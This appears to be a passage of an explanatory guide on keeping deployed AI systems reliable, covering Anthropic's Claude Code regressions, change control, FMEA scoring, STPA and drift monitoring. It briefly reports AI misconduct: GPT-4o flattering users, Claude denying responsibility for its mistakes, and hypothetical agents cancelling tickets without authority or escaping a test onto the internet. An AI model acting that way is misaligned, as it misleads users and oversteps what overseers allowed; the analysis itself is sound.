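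On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. The aim was to restrain Opus 4.7, a wordier model released the same day. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests in which they removed one line of the prompt at a time, and on one of these tests the instruction caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not name the test or say how many others showed no effect, so 3% is not an estimate of how much worse the tool became overall. The drop in both models makes a chance result less likely.

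### One programmer's logs

While Anthropic was investigating, a group of users published their own measurements in a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the poster as Stella Laurenzo, who leads AI work at the chip maker AMD. The data came from the programmer Ben Vanik, whose *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) analyses 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from Vanik's logs.

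The most useful measure is the number of files the model read per edit, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it.

| Period (2026) | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Vanik also had to interrupt the model more often, 5.9 times per 1,000 actions in the last period compared with 0.9 in the first. A script he wrote to catch the model stopping early or denying responsibility for its mistakes fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March. The report contrasts this with zero before that date, but the comparison is weak because Vanik built the script in response to the behaviour it counts.

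The timing does not fit Anthropic's explanation well. By the week of 16 February the model had already fallen to 2.8 reads per edit, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Most of the fall came before any of the three changes Anthropic later confirmed. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, pointed to another change, on 9 February, when the newly released Opus 4.6 began setting its own reasoning length. Vanik replied that the problem persisted with this feature off and effort set to the maximum.

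Cherny later examined five sessions from another user, all run at high effort. Cherny found that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic's published account does not list this feature among the causes. It may have been a fourth fault, or a weakness of the new model that affected only some users.

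Vanik's work had also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and more than 14,000 in each of the others. A model may need to read less for some kinds of task, so part of the fall in reading could be the kind of input drift the airline would see during a strike. The logs are good evidence that one demanding user's experience got much worse, but they can't show how much of the decline came from the new model, Anthropic's changes or a different mix of work.

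### Overlapping changes and early complaints

| Fault | Part of the system | In service | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Restored the previous version |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Serving | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | Corrected the routing |
| Stray characters in replies | Serving | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Reversed the setting |
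| Likeliest token sometimes lost | Serving | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Restored older code, then replaced the shortcut |
| Default effort too low | Surrounding software | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Restored the default |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Surrounding software | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Corrected the code |
| Replies too short | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Removed the instruction |

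Only the first of these faults was in the model's weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) likewise attributes Claude Code's problems to the software around the models, not the models themselves. A developer can therefore truthfully tell a customer that the model is the same even when the service has become worse.

Which faults affect a customer also depends on how it reaches the model. The routing error affected companies that rented the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, as the fictional airline does, but the faults in Claude Code did not. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which the airline could have used instead, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4.

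Overlapping changes and faults made every investigation harder. At the end of August 2025, all three serving faults were active at once and caused different symptoms on different chips, so users' complaints contradicted one another. From 26 March to 7 April 2026, a Claude Code user might have been affected by the model's low effort, its lost reasoning, both or neither. The brevity instruction and a new model both arrived on 16 April, so comparing the tool before and after that date measured both changes at once. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had combined the changes in one model.

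In both Anthropic cases, users complained well before the company confirmed that they were right. With Claude Code, about seven weeks passed between the first complaints in early March and the published explanation on 23 April. Nolan (2026) reported on the dispute nine days before that explanation, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and others told Fortune (2026) that the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit".

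Anthropic had a fair reason for caution, since people complain about popular models all the time and the early reports looked like the usual variation. Users were also better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. Many believed that Claude got worse during American business hours because the servers were busy, but Vanik's logs did not clearly support this. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was lower outside working hours than during them, though it varied widely from hour to hour.

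All three changes to Claude Code were meant to save time or computing, and performance shortcuts contributed to two of the three serving faults. None of these changes fixed something that users had reported as giving wrong answers. RCM would have required someone to say which failure each change prevented and to weigh that against the failures it might cause. The change to the effort setting had a good reason, since it addressed the apparent freezing. Deleting old reasoning meant that restarting after an idle hour took less computing, which seems too small a benefit to justify interfering with the model's record of its own work.

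These accounts don't give a failure rate. Developers publish them when a fault has become too public to ignore, so the sample leaves out updates that went well and faults that nobody noticed. It favours obvious faults, such as flattery or Thai characters, over subtle ones, such as a slightly higher share of wrong refund answers. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of changes. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, but neither company says how many prompts, settings and server programs it changed without incident. That number must be large for Claude Code, which advanced from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between two of the repairs.

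### Soak periods, gradual rollouts and line-by-line tests

*Change control* is the practice of recording, testing and approving each change and keeping a way to undo it. Both companies promised more of it. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. Anthropic promised in 2025 to make its tests more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems customers use. In 2026 it promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and *soak periods* for any change that might reduce the quality of the model's work. A soak period is a set time during which a change must run without trouble before it is released more widely.

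A gradual rollout gives a change to a small share of users first. Suppose an edit to the airline's system prompt makes another 3.5% of refund answers wrong. With 2,000 refund questions a day, that is 70 more wrong answers daily, or 280 if staff take four days to notice. If only 5% of customers receive the new prompt, the four-day total is 14.

But staff may not notice as quickly when fewer customers are affected. If it takes 280 wrong answers to produce enough complaints, the small rollout will run for 80 days and do the same harm. A smaller rollout reduces harm in proportion to its size if staff detect the fault after a fixed time, but not at all if they detect it only after a fixed number of errors. Anthropic's routing error was closer to the second case, because it went unexplained for over three weeks while it affected only 0.8% of requests. Someone therefore needs to compare the small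 group with everyone else during a gradual rollout, though a small decline is still hard to see in a small group.

Both companies already had versions of this safeguard when the faults got through. OpenAI tried its update on a small number of users, and in 2025 Anthropic was already sending changes to small "canary" groups first. Weeks of internal testing, in effect a soak period, found nothing wrong with the brevity instruction because the tests were too narrow, and more time would not have helped. A soak period could have caught the bug that deleted reasoning, since idle sessions accumulate with time, but only if it ran on the version that customers used. Anthropic's staff were often running a different one. The company now says that more of them will use the public version, which is in line with Pan and colleagues' rule that a test result applies only to the configuration tested.

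Removing a prompt's lines one at a time and testing the result, which researchers call *ablation*, has a better record, although that record is a single success. It found the harmful instruction four days after release, when weeks of ordinary testing had not. Ablation can miss the problem when two lines do the same damage. If one line limits replies to 100 words and another asks for brevity, removing either may change little because the other still shortens the replies. Removing each line of a 20-line prompt takes 20 tests, but removing every pair takes 190, and Anthropic intends to run its tests separately for each model.

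Anthropic also tried an automated reviewer on the code that had caused the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers supplied all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the code was faulty. They did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms about sound code, which determines whether programmers will keep reading its warnings.

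Some engineers thought Anthropic had chosen the wrong kind of test in 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known result. A unit test could check, for example, that the shortcut always keeps the likeliest token. Hearn had a point, because such a test is easy to run and interpret, while a general test of the model's answers may miss an occasional lost token. But this defect appeared only in certain configurations and came and went with unrelated operations, so a unit test could easily have missed it too.

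Neither company has published figures comparing faults before and after its new measures. Anthropic's own history is the closest thing to a trial. After the serving faults, it promised better checks on its production systems. Anthropic says that when complaints returned in March 2026, it could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly, which may be a result of the earlier work. It still needed weeks to find the new faults, which were in Claude Code and its system prompt, and its internal tests did not reproduce them at first.

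OpenAI's promise to listen to uneasy testers is harder to assess. Their doubts about GPT-4o look right in hindsight, but OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar doubts about models that turned out well. If they object to most releases, a rule that lets them block a launch would stop good updates along with bad ones. OpenAI could check how reliable these doubts are by having testers record their verdicts before each release and comparing them with what users later report.

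The airline can apply the cheapest of these measures itself. It can keep a dated list of every change to its prompt, documents, filter and software, including any the developer announces, and make risky changes on different days. If complaints about refunds jump on a Thursday, staff can look up what changed that day and the day before. Anthropic's engineers had no clear way to make that connection on 29 August 2025, when the routine traffic change coincided with the surge in complaints.

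## How do engineers list and rank the ways a deployed AI system can fail?

A dated list of changes helps the airline trace a fault after customers have complained. To look for faults beforehand, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team writes down how a system could fail, why, and with what result, then ranks the entries. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces FMEA to a 1949 US military standard and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. In RCM, engineers use FMEA to work out what could cause each functional failure, what would happen then and how much it would matter.

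### Filling in the worksheet

The team should come from several departments. The airline might bring together an engineer, a refund specialist from customer service and a lawyer. They take one function at a time and fill in a row for each way it could fail.

Suppose they begin with the function of answering refund questions according to current policy. One failure mode is that the ticket type no longer reaches the model. A possible cause is an update to the booking software that renames a field. The effect is that the model cannot tell a flexible ticket from a cheap one, so it applies the wrong rules. The present control, which is the airline's existing means of preventing or noticing the fault, is an error log. But the software accepts an empty field as normal, so the log would not record the fault.

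The team then gives the row three scores from 1 to 10. *Severity* (S) runs from an effect that nobody notices to a danger to life without warning. *Occurrence* (O) is how often the cause arises. *Detection* (D) runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: 1 means that the present controls would almost certainly catch the fault, and 10 means that they could not. The product of the three is the *risk priority number*:

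*RPN = S × O × D*

It can be anything from 1 to 1,000, and teams traditionally work on the highest numbers first. An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, which is why engineers wanted a single number to sort by. Here are five rows for the airline, with invented scores:

| Function and failure mode | Cause | Effect | Present control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund answers: the search returns last year's policy | Nobody removed the old document | The assistant refuses refunds that customers are owed | Staff check 50 answers a month | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
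| Refund answers: the ticket type does not reach the model | An update renames a field | The assistant applies the wrong fare rules | Error log, which ignores empty fields | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Harm filter: every reply passes | An update disconnects the filter | A dangerous reply could reach a customer | Customer complaints | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Handover: staff receive questions that the documents answer | The search misses passages when customers use unusual words | Customers queue and staff lose time | Weekly count of handovers | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
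| Refund answers: no replies | The password to the developer's servers expires | Customers get no answer | Alarm when replies stop | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |

As Barsalou notes, the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the chain the team is examining. For the company that makes the booking software, the renamed field is the failure mode, and the cause is a programmer who did not check which customers used the field. The team's choice of label matters less than whether the row leads to something the airline can change.

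### Why 162 and 160 are not nearly equal

A disconnected filter is rare, but it could expose a customer to a dangerous reply and might go unnoticed for months. Needless handovers happen often, annoy people and show up in the weekly count. The two failures have risk priority numbers (RPNs) of 162 and 160, so a team that sorted by RPN would treat them as about equally urgent.

The scores are ranks, and ranks cannot sensibly be multiplied. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that a rank gives only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Multiplication requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as euros or minutes.

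For example, suppose the team raises the severity of needless handovers from 4 to 5. They are still the mildest of the five faults, so the order of severity doesn't change. But their RPN rises to 200, which moves them above both the filter and the renamed field in the ranking.

The steps on a scale can also differ greatly in size. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, describes its occurrence and detection scales as highly non-linear but still multiplies the scores, for consistency and convenience. If an occurrence score of 2 meant once in ten years and an 8 meant every day, the second event would be 3,650 times as frequent as the first, but the formula would give it only four times the weight.

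*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* (2005) adds that small changes in a score can have very different effects. Adding one point to the filter's severity or detection score raises its RPN by 18, while adding one point to its occurrence score raises it by 81 and moves the filter from third place to first. The filter's rank therefore depends most on its occurrence score, for which the team has the least evidence because nobody at the airline knows how often the filter fails.

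Wheeler also finds that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs. An RPN of 360, out of a maximum of 1,000, is higher than the RPNs of 862 combinations. By the car industry's definitions, a safety hazard that occurs without warning and a cosmetic flaw can both score 360 when each affects one car in three. The scores are equal because engineers have a fair chance of catching the hazard before production and no chance of catching the flaw.

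Multiplication does work with real quantities. Pan and colleagues estimate the risk from an AI agent's rule violations as the probability of a violation times its average severity. If the airline knew that it made 40 needless handovers a day at €3 each, it could calculate a cost of €120 a day. Few operators have such counts for their rarer faults. Pan and colleagues also warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can mislead.

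### Putting severity first

Wheeler instead suggests writing the scores side by side as a three-digit code, in the order severity, occurrence, detection. The filter fault becomes 929 and the needless handovers 485. Sorting the codes from high to low puts the filter fault at the top of the airline's list, followed by the outdated policy (756), the renamed field (738), the expired password (622) and the handovers. Wheeler would use ratings from 1 to 5, because the 125 possible combinations are more than enough.

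The ranking method can change which failure a hospital works on first. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports on a British radiotherapy centre that treats lung cancer. The highest risk priority number (RPN) there, 400, went to coaching a patient's breathing when free breathing would have been better, a mistake with a severity of 5. Overriding a failed dose check had a severity of 9 but ranked lower, with an RPN of 360. A code that ranks failures by severity first reversed their order.

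A reader commenting on Wheeler's article pointed out a weakness of severity-first ranking by asking whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code puts 811 first, so a fault that almost never happens, and that the controls would catch, ranks above a slightly milder one that happens constantly and that nobody can detect. Likewise, the airline's expired password ranks above the needless handovers, even though an alarm would reveal it within minutes. The team can use the code to choose which serious faults to look at first, but it still has to judge how much work each deserves.

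Car makers have moved in the same direction with a less rigid rule. The manual from their industry body, AIAG (2008), already advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk, and Quality Digest (2020) reports that the older approach required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN. In 2019 a joint American and German handbook introduced *action priority*, a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three scores. SAE International (2021) then added the method to its FMEA standard. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. Barsalou gives the example of two faults that both have an RPN of 120. The one with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 gets a high priority, while the one with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10 gets a low one.

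The airline's filter fault also falls in a high-priority row. The team would therefore have to improve something or write down why the present controls are good enough, which would be hard when complaints are the only control. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to see whether the new method required more work. Acting on high and medium priorities took about as many actions as the common practice of acting on every RPN of 100 or more, and acting on high priorities alone took fewer.

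Industries outside car making also use a separate rule for the worst outcomes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks.

No formula can help much if people disagree about the scores. At the radiotherapy centre, staff first scored 34 failure modes individually, and for half of them the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. They settled the differences in a meeting. Such a consensus may reflect better information or only the most confident person's opinion, so the airline should record the reason for each score. If its lawyer gives the outdated policy a severity of 9 and its engineer gives it a 4, they probably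 have different effects in mind, and their disagreement is more informative than the average of 6.5.

### Four places to look for failures

The five rows in the airline's worksheet mostly concern parts and connections. A team that used only these rows would miss failures that arise when an AI system takes several steps, acts on its own or works with other systems. Pan and colleagues therefore sort failures into four levels.

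| Level | What goes wrong | An example at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, data, search or servers produce a bad result | The assistant states last year's refund rule |
| 2. Operational loop | The system chooses the wrong step, skips a check or fails to stop | The assistant repeats a failed search twelve times before it calls a member of staff |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The system does something that nobody authorised | The assistant, which can cancel bookings, cancels the whole family's tickets when one person asks for a refund |
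| 4. Network and governance | Several AI systems, or the people in charge of them, combine badly | One assistant summarises a complaint and leaves out a death in the family, so a second one refuses the bereavement fare |

They class the real Air Canada case mainly as a level 1 failure. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less obvious. Level 2 concerns whether the system carried out its checks and stopped when it should have, while level 3 concerns whether the resulting action was within its authority. An assistant could check everything carefully and still cancel tickets it had no authority to cancel. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program.

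A serious incident can involve every level. In one example, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test finds a way onto the internet, continues when it should have stopped, affects real systems without permission and exposes weak supervision of the test. The levels are therefore more useful as a list of places to look for failures than as categories for classifying incidents.

Pan and colleagues also provide a table of 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores. It is a good start for a worksheet, though each user has to adapt it. For example, the table lists a surge in error messages as one warning sign of a failed connection to an outside tool. The airline's renamed field would cause no such surge, because the software accepts the empty field. The table also lists a control that checks whether data has the expected format, which would catch the problem if the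 airline made the ticket type a required field.

### Ten thousand findings and one wrong template

FMEA can also help people decide which alarms from a running system to investigate. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried this with an early-stage AI system for auditing company accounts. They created 120 bundles of synthetic documents, each with ten files such as invoices, bank statements and shipping records from a fictional manufacturer. They ran the system twice on 100 of the bundles, once with clean documents and once with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The other 20 had only a clean run, for 220 runs in all.

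Boston and colleagues' monitoring programs produced 10,453 findings. A sorting rule based on severity levels from a US military standard sent 10,210 lower-severity findings to automatic tracking and the other 243 to people. The researchers present this as a 43-fold cut in the number of findings that analysts must read.

That figure is less meaningful than it seems because 220 of the 243 findings came from an error in the simulator, leaving only 23 others. The simulator counted hidden files created by Mac computers, so it expected 20 documents in each bundle instead of ten. The rule also used only severity levels, which the researchers had set in advance for each monitoring program. The experiment therefore shows that a computer can sort findings by their assigned severity levels, but not that those levels were right.

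The monitoring results looked the same for runs with planted errors as for clean runs. The auditing system had two faults in how its parts fitted together: it read every document with a template meant for invoices, and the step that should have compared documents received none. The system reported no accounting errors in any run. The template fault alone set off about 46 findings per run, whether or not the accounts contained a mistake.

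The airline could have the same problem. If the ticket type never reached the model, the assistant would give so many wrong answers that staff would hardly notice a few more from an outdated policy. Boston and colleagues conclude that operators should start monitoring early and repair the connections between parts first. Their conclusion follows for a fault that affects every input in the same way, but a fault that affected only long documents would leave errors in short ones visible.

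But they did not follow that advice in their own sorting rule. The rule classed the template findings as marginal and sent all 10,057 to automatic tracking, although the wrong template was one of the two faults that made the system useless. A better rule would have grouped the repeated findings and sent one to an engineer. The study also covers only one system and one audit procedure, and it has no data from real use. Four of its five authors work at Reins AI, which has published a white paper on the reliability and repair of AI agents, so they may gain commercially if companies adopt this kind of monitoring.

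### Accidents in which nothing is broken

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object to FMEA because engineers use it to look for parts that fail, but accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of their examples, from the coast of Washington state, a car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

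The airline's assistant could fail in a similar way. The filter's standard allows it to block 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, or at least ten a day if each of the 10,000 daily conversations contains at least one. The handover rule does not apply when the assistant has found the right answer and the filter has blocked it. Some customers would therefore get no reply, even though the search, the model, the filter and the handover all met their standards.

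Leveson and Thomas propose a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of controllers, which give commands to other parts and receive feedback from them. Next it asks how each command could be unsafe. Finally, it looks for causes, such as late or missing feedback, that could lead a controller to give an unsafe command.

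In the third step, the team considers four ways a command can go wrong: it is not given, it is given when it should not be, it is given at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For example, the assistant might never hand a conversation over to staff, as with the blocked replies. It might hand over 2,000 conversations when staff can take 300. It might hand one over only after wrongly telling the customer that no refund is due. Or it might take a conversation back before staff have finished.

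Defenders of FMEA can reply that a team can list connections as items, with their own functions and failure modes. Barsalou describes the diagrams that car designers draw before they start, which show how parts interact with one another, other systems and the customer. The airline could add a row for the connection between the filter and the customer, with the function "tell the customer what happens after a block". RCM also starts from what users need, so a rental car that will not leave the ferry counts as a functional failure even if no part is broken.

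This answers much of the objection, but the number of rows grows quickly. The six parts of a deployed AI system have 15 possible pairs, and adding customers and staff raises that to 28. Barsalou also acknowledges that FMEA tends to miss failures that need several events at once, such as Anthropic's lost-token fault, which needed both a defect and the removal of a workaround.

The evidence that STPA does better is still thin. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They are its leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an advanced AI model and finds that it can identify causes an unstructured analysis may miss. This is weaker evidence than outperforming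 a well-made FMEA would be.

STPA helps with hazards that do not involve a faulty part. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns each hazard into a rule that the system must satisfy. One rule is that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual abilities. If the model's abilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. An FMEA of the airline's filter might miss this case, because replacing the model with a more capable one does not change the filter.

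The airline could use FMEA for most of the system and keep STPA for the few commands that could do serious harm if issued at the wrong moment, such as cancelling a booking.

### What practitioners thought

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies about FMEA and STPA. The interviewees assessed machine-learning products for social and ethical risks, such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the interviewee for ten minutes.

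The interviewees strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that often depended on improvised discussion. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, and some said they already did something similar. Many preferred the way STPA begins with the people who could be harmed. But STPA was less familiar, and they wanted concrete evidence of its benefits before they invested in it.

They also had doubts about filling in the columns. One researcher said that the functions of a large model are spread throughout it, so a team cannot divide the model into parts as it would a machine. Another did not know whether some future harms were 10% or 90% likely, which makes an occurrence score little more than a guess. Several asked how either method could work for a language model with no defined use or with many.

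These objections apply more to developers than to the airline, which knows what its assistant is for. The airline can treat the model as a single item and ask how its refund answers could be wrong, without explaining how the model works internally. A developer would have to analyze each main use of its model separately or accept a very general analysis.

The interviewees were also concerned about the companies themselves, where product teams earned recognition for launching features and risk work could delay a launch. One product manager thought firms would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering spread in medicine and car making along with new regulation, so a better worksheet may not be enough.

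These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and only two of the 30 were engineers by job title. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In a newer study, *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents discuss risks they have already tried to reduce. Each developer puts one risk in the middle of a *bow-tie diagram*, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and adds the controls used against them. The diagram has a separate place for measures that limit the damage after a failure, which an FMEA row can lack.

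### Failures that nobody has imagined

One of Rismani's interviewees asked how to find risks they were "currently unaware of". A team cannot list such risks on a worksheet, and it can also leave out failures that other people know well. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two hospital teams that had each analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Both teams missed failures that other health workers identified, including the type that hospital staff reported most often. The airline should therefore read its complaints and incident records before it asks anyone to imagine new faults.

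Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many failure modes are still unlisted. If one team lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team has found half of what the first found. If its 15 are also half of all the failure modes, there are about 30, and the two teams together have listed 25. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious failures and miss the strange ones.

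A worksheet can still help with an unforeseen cause if it includes controls that measure the function directly. If staff compare a random sample of refund answers with the policy, they can notice a rise in errors whether the cause is an old document, a renamed field or something unforeseen. The team can add a row with the cause "unknown" and name the person who may switch the assistant off while engineers investigate.

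Rows also need to be general enough to cover bugs nobody foresaw, but specific enough to suggest a test. Hardly anyone would have predicted the exact bug that deleted the model's reasoning in Claude Code, but a row for "the model loses earlier text that it needs" could have led to a test of long sessions with a break in the middle. A row for "software error" would have been too vague to suggest any test. Flattery, the problem with OpenAI's model, was already a known failure mode, and a worksheet would have shown that it had no control.

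After each real failure, engineers in other industries record it, find the cause and check that the repair worked. Pan and colleagues recommend the same procedure for AI. The airline could also record whether the failure was already on its list. If seven of its next ten incidents were not, the team would need to rethink the list before debating the scores.

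## Which signals warn that a model is getting worse?

Before a worn pump bearing fails, it usually vibrates more and later becomes noisy and hot. Eventually it seizes and stops the pump. Engineers call the point when they can first detect the problem P, for potential failure, and the point when the pump no longer does its job F, for functional failure. The time between the two is the *P-F interval*.

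This interval determines how often to inspect. Suppose technicians can detect the extra vibration eight weeks before the bearing seizes. If they measure it every ten weeks, a bearing can start to fail and seize between two visits. The usual rule of thumb is to leave no more than half the P-F interval between inspections, which here means inspecting at least every four weeks. If the P-F interval is *L* and the inspections are *I* apart, the shortest warning is *L − I*, or four weeks in this case. That is enough if a new bearing takes a week to arrive. If it takes six weeks, the technicians have to measure every two weeks.

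Condition monitoring does not require knowing a bearing's age, so it also suits equipment with no typical age of failure, which includes most AI systems.

### Failures that give notice and failures that don't

Some AI failures develop slowly enough to be caught early. An assistant that answered refund questions from memory would fall from 99% correct to the airline's minimum of 98% over about ten weeks as the rules changed. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of one model's requests for more than three weeks before a change in traffic raised the share to 16%. Those weeks were a P-F interval, the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure itself, but nobody used them to prevent the failure. Sometimes the warning appears in a measurement other than the error rate. A random forest that forecasts share prices can fail abruptly with no warning in its errors, but the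 gap between the current price and the highest price in its training data shrinks beforehand.

Other failures are immediate. A renamed field makes the next refund answer wrong, and GPT-4o's flattery came with the update. Such faults have no P-F interval, so more frequent inspection can shorten them but not prevent them. If a fault causes 70 wrong answers a day, finding it on the second day instead of the tenth prevents 560 wrong answers. Since these faults mostly follow changes, the airline should check most often in the hours after each change instead of spacing its checks evenly.

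The length of the warning also depends on how much margin the system has. The pump that can deliver 1,000 litres a minute when users need 800 can decline for a long time before it fails. The airline's assistant gets 98.55% of refund answers right in a normal week against a standard of 98%, so its accuracy can fall only about half a percentage point before it misses the standard.

### From the customer's question to the harm

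An operator can take measurements at several points between a customer's question and the harm that a wrong answer does. Measurements near the question come quickly but are weak evidence of harm. Those near the harm are better evidence, but they come late. For the airline they might look like this:

| Signal | Example | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Share of questions about strikes | Minutes to a day | Changes in the right answer |
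| Output statistics | Length of replies, share of handovers to staff | Minutes to a day | Wrong answers that look like right ones |
| Confidence and calibration | Probability that the model assigns to its answer | None for confidence; calibration has to wait for checked answers | Confident mistakes |
| Scored samples | Staff or another model compare answers with the policy | Hours to weeks | Rare faults, and mistakes that the grader shares |
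| User complaints | A customer disputes a refusal | Days to weeks | Errors that customers don't notice or that favour them |
| Confirmed outcomes | A court decides what the airline owed | Months | Cases that nobody pursues |

Output statistics are easy to compute and can be surprisingly useful. A program that counted characters from unexpected alphabets could have detected the Thai text in Claude's English replies, and Vanik's count of files read per edit fell by more than half within weeks. But statistics such as reply length can miss false answers, because a reply that wrongly says "you are not entitled to a refund" is about as long as one that says so correctly.

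A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A drop in average confidence can be a sign that customers are asking unfamiliar questions. But the model may be just as confident about an old rule as about a new one, so average confidence is not a reliable way to detect that the document search has returned last year's policy.

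Confirming outcomes can take a long time in other businesses too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of card fraud, which a bank may confirm only after a chargeback, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when a treatment prevents the illness that a model predicted.

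### Putting a number on drift

The *population stability index* (PSI) is a common measure of how far inputs or outputs have moved. An operator sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's old share *p* with its new share *q*:

*PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)*

Suppose 50% of the airline's conversations used to be about bookings, 30% about baggage and 20% about refunds, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Bookings contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022. Baggage contributes nothing. Refunds contribute (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041. The PSI is the sum of these contributions, about 0.063.

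A common alarm threshold is 0.2, so this change would not trigger an alarm even though refund questions had risen from 2,000 to 3,000 a day. The choice of bins matters as much as the threshold. If the airline sorted refund questions into those about strikes and all others, the PSI would be 0.89 for the strike week, when the share about strikes rose from 5% to 40%. If it used only the three broad topics, it could miss the strike entirely. The PSI can also stay at zero during concept drift, such as the change to the cancellation rule, because customers may keep asking the same questions.

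### Why daily tests cry wolf

A statistical test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the airline runs one such test a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, if the tests are independent. If it tests 14 measurements a day, it runs 420 tests in 30 days and can expect 21 false alarms. Staff will probably stop reading the alarms after a few weeks.

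Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, by drawing each day's batch at random from the same census records. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when a batch held 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. There were no false alarms with 300 or more records. Small batches differ by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.03 for 300. The airline has plenty of refund questions in total, but it would have this problem if it charted each country and ticket type separately.

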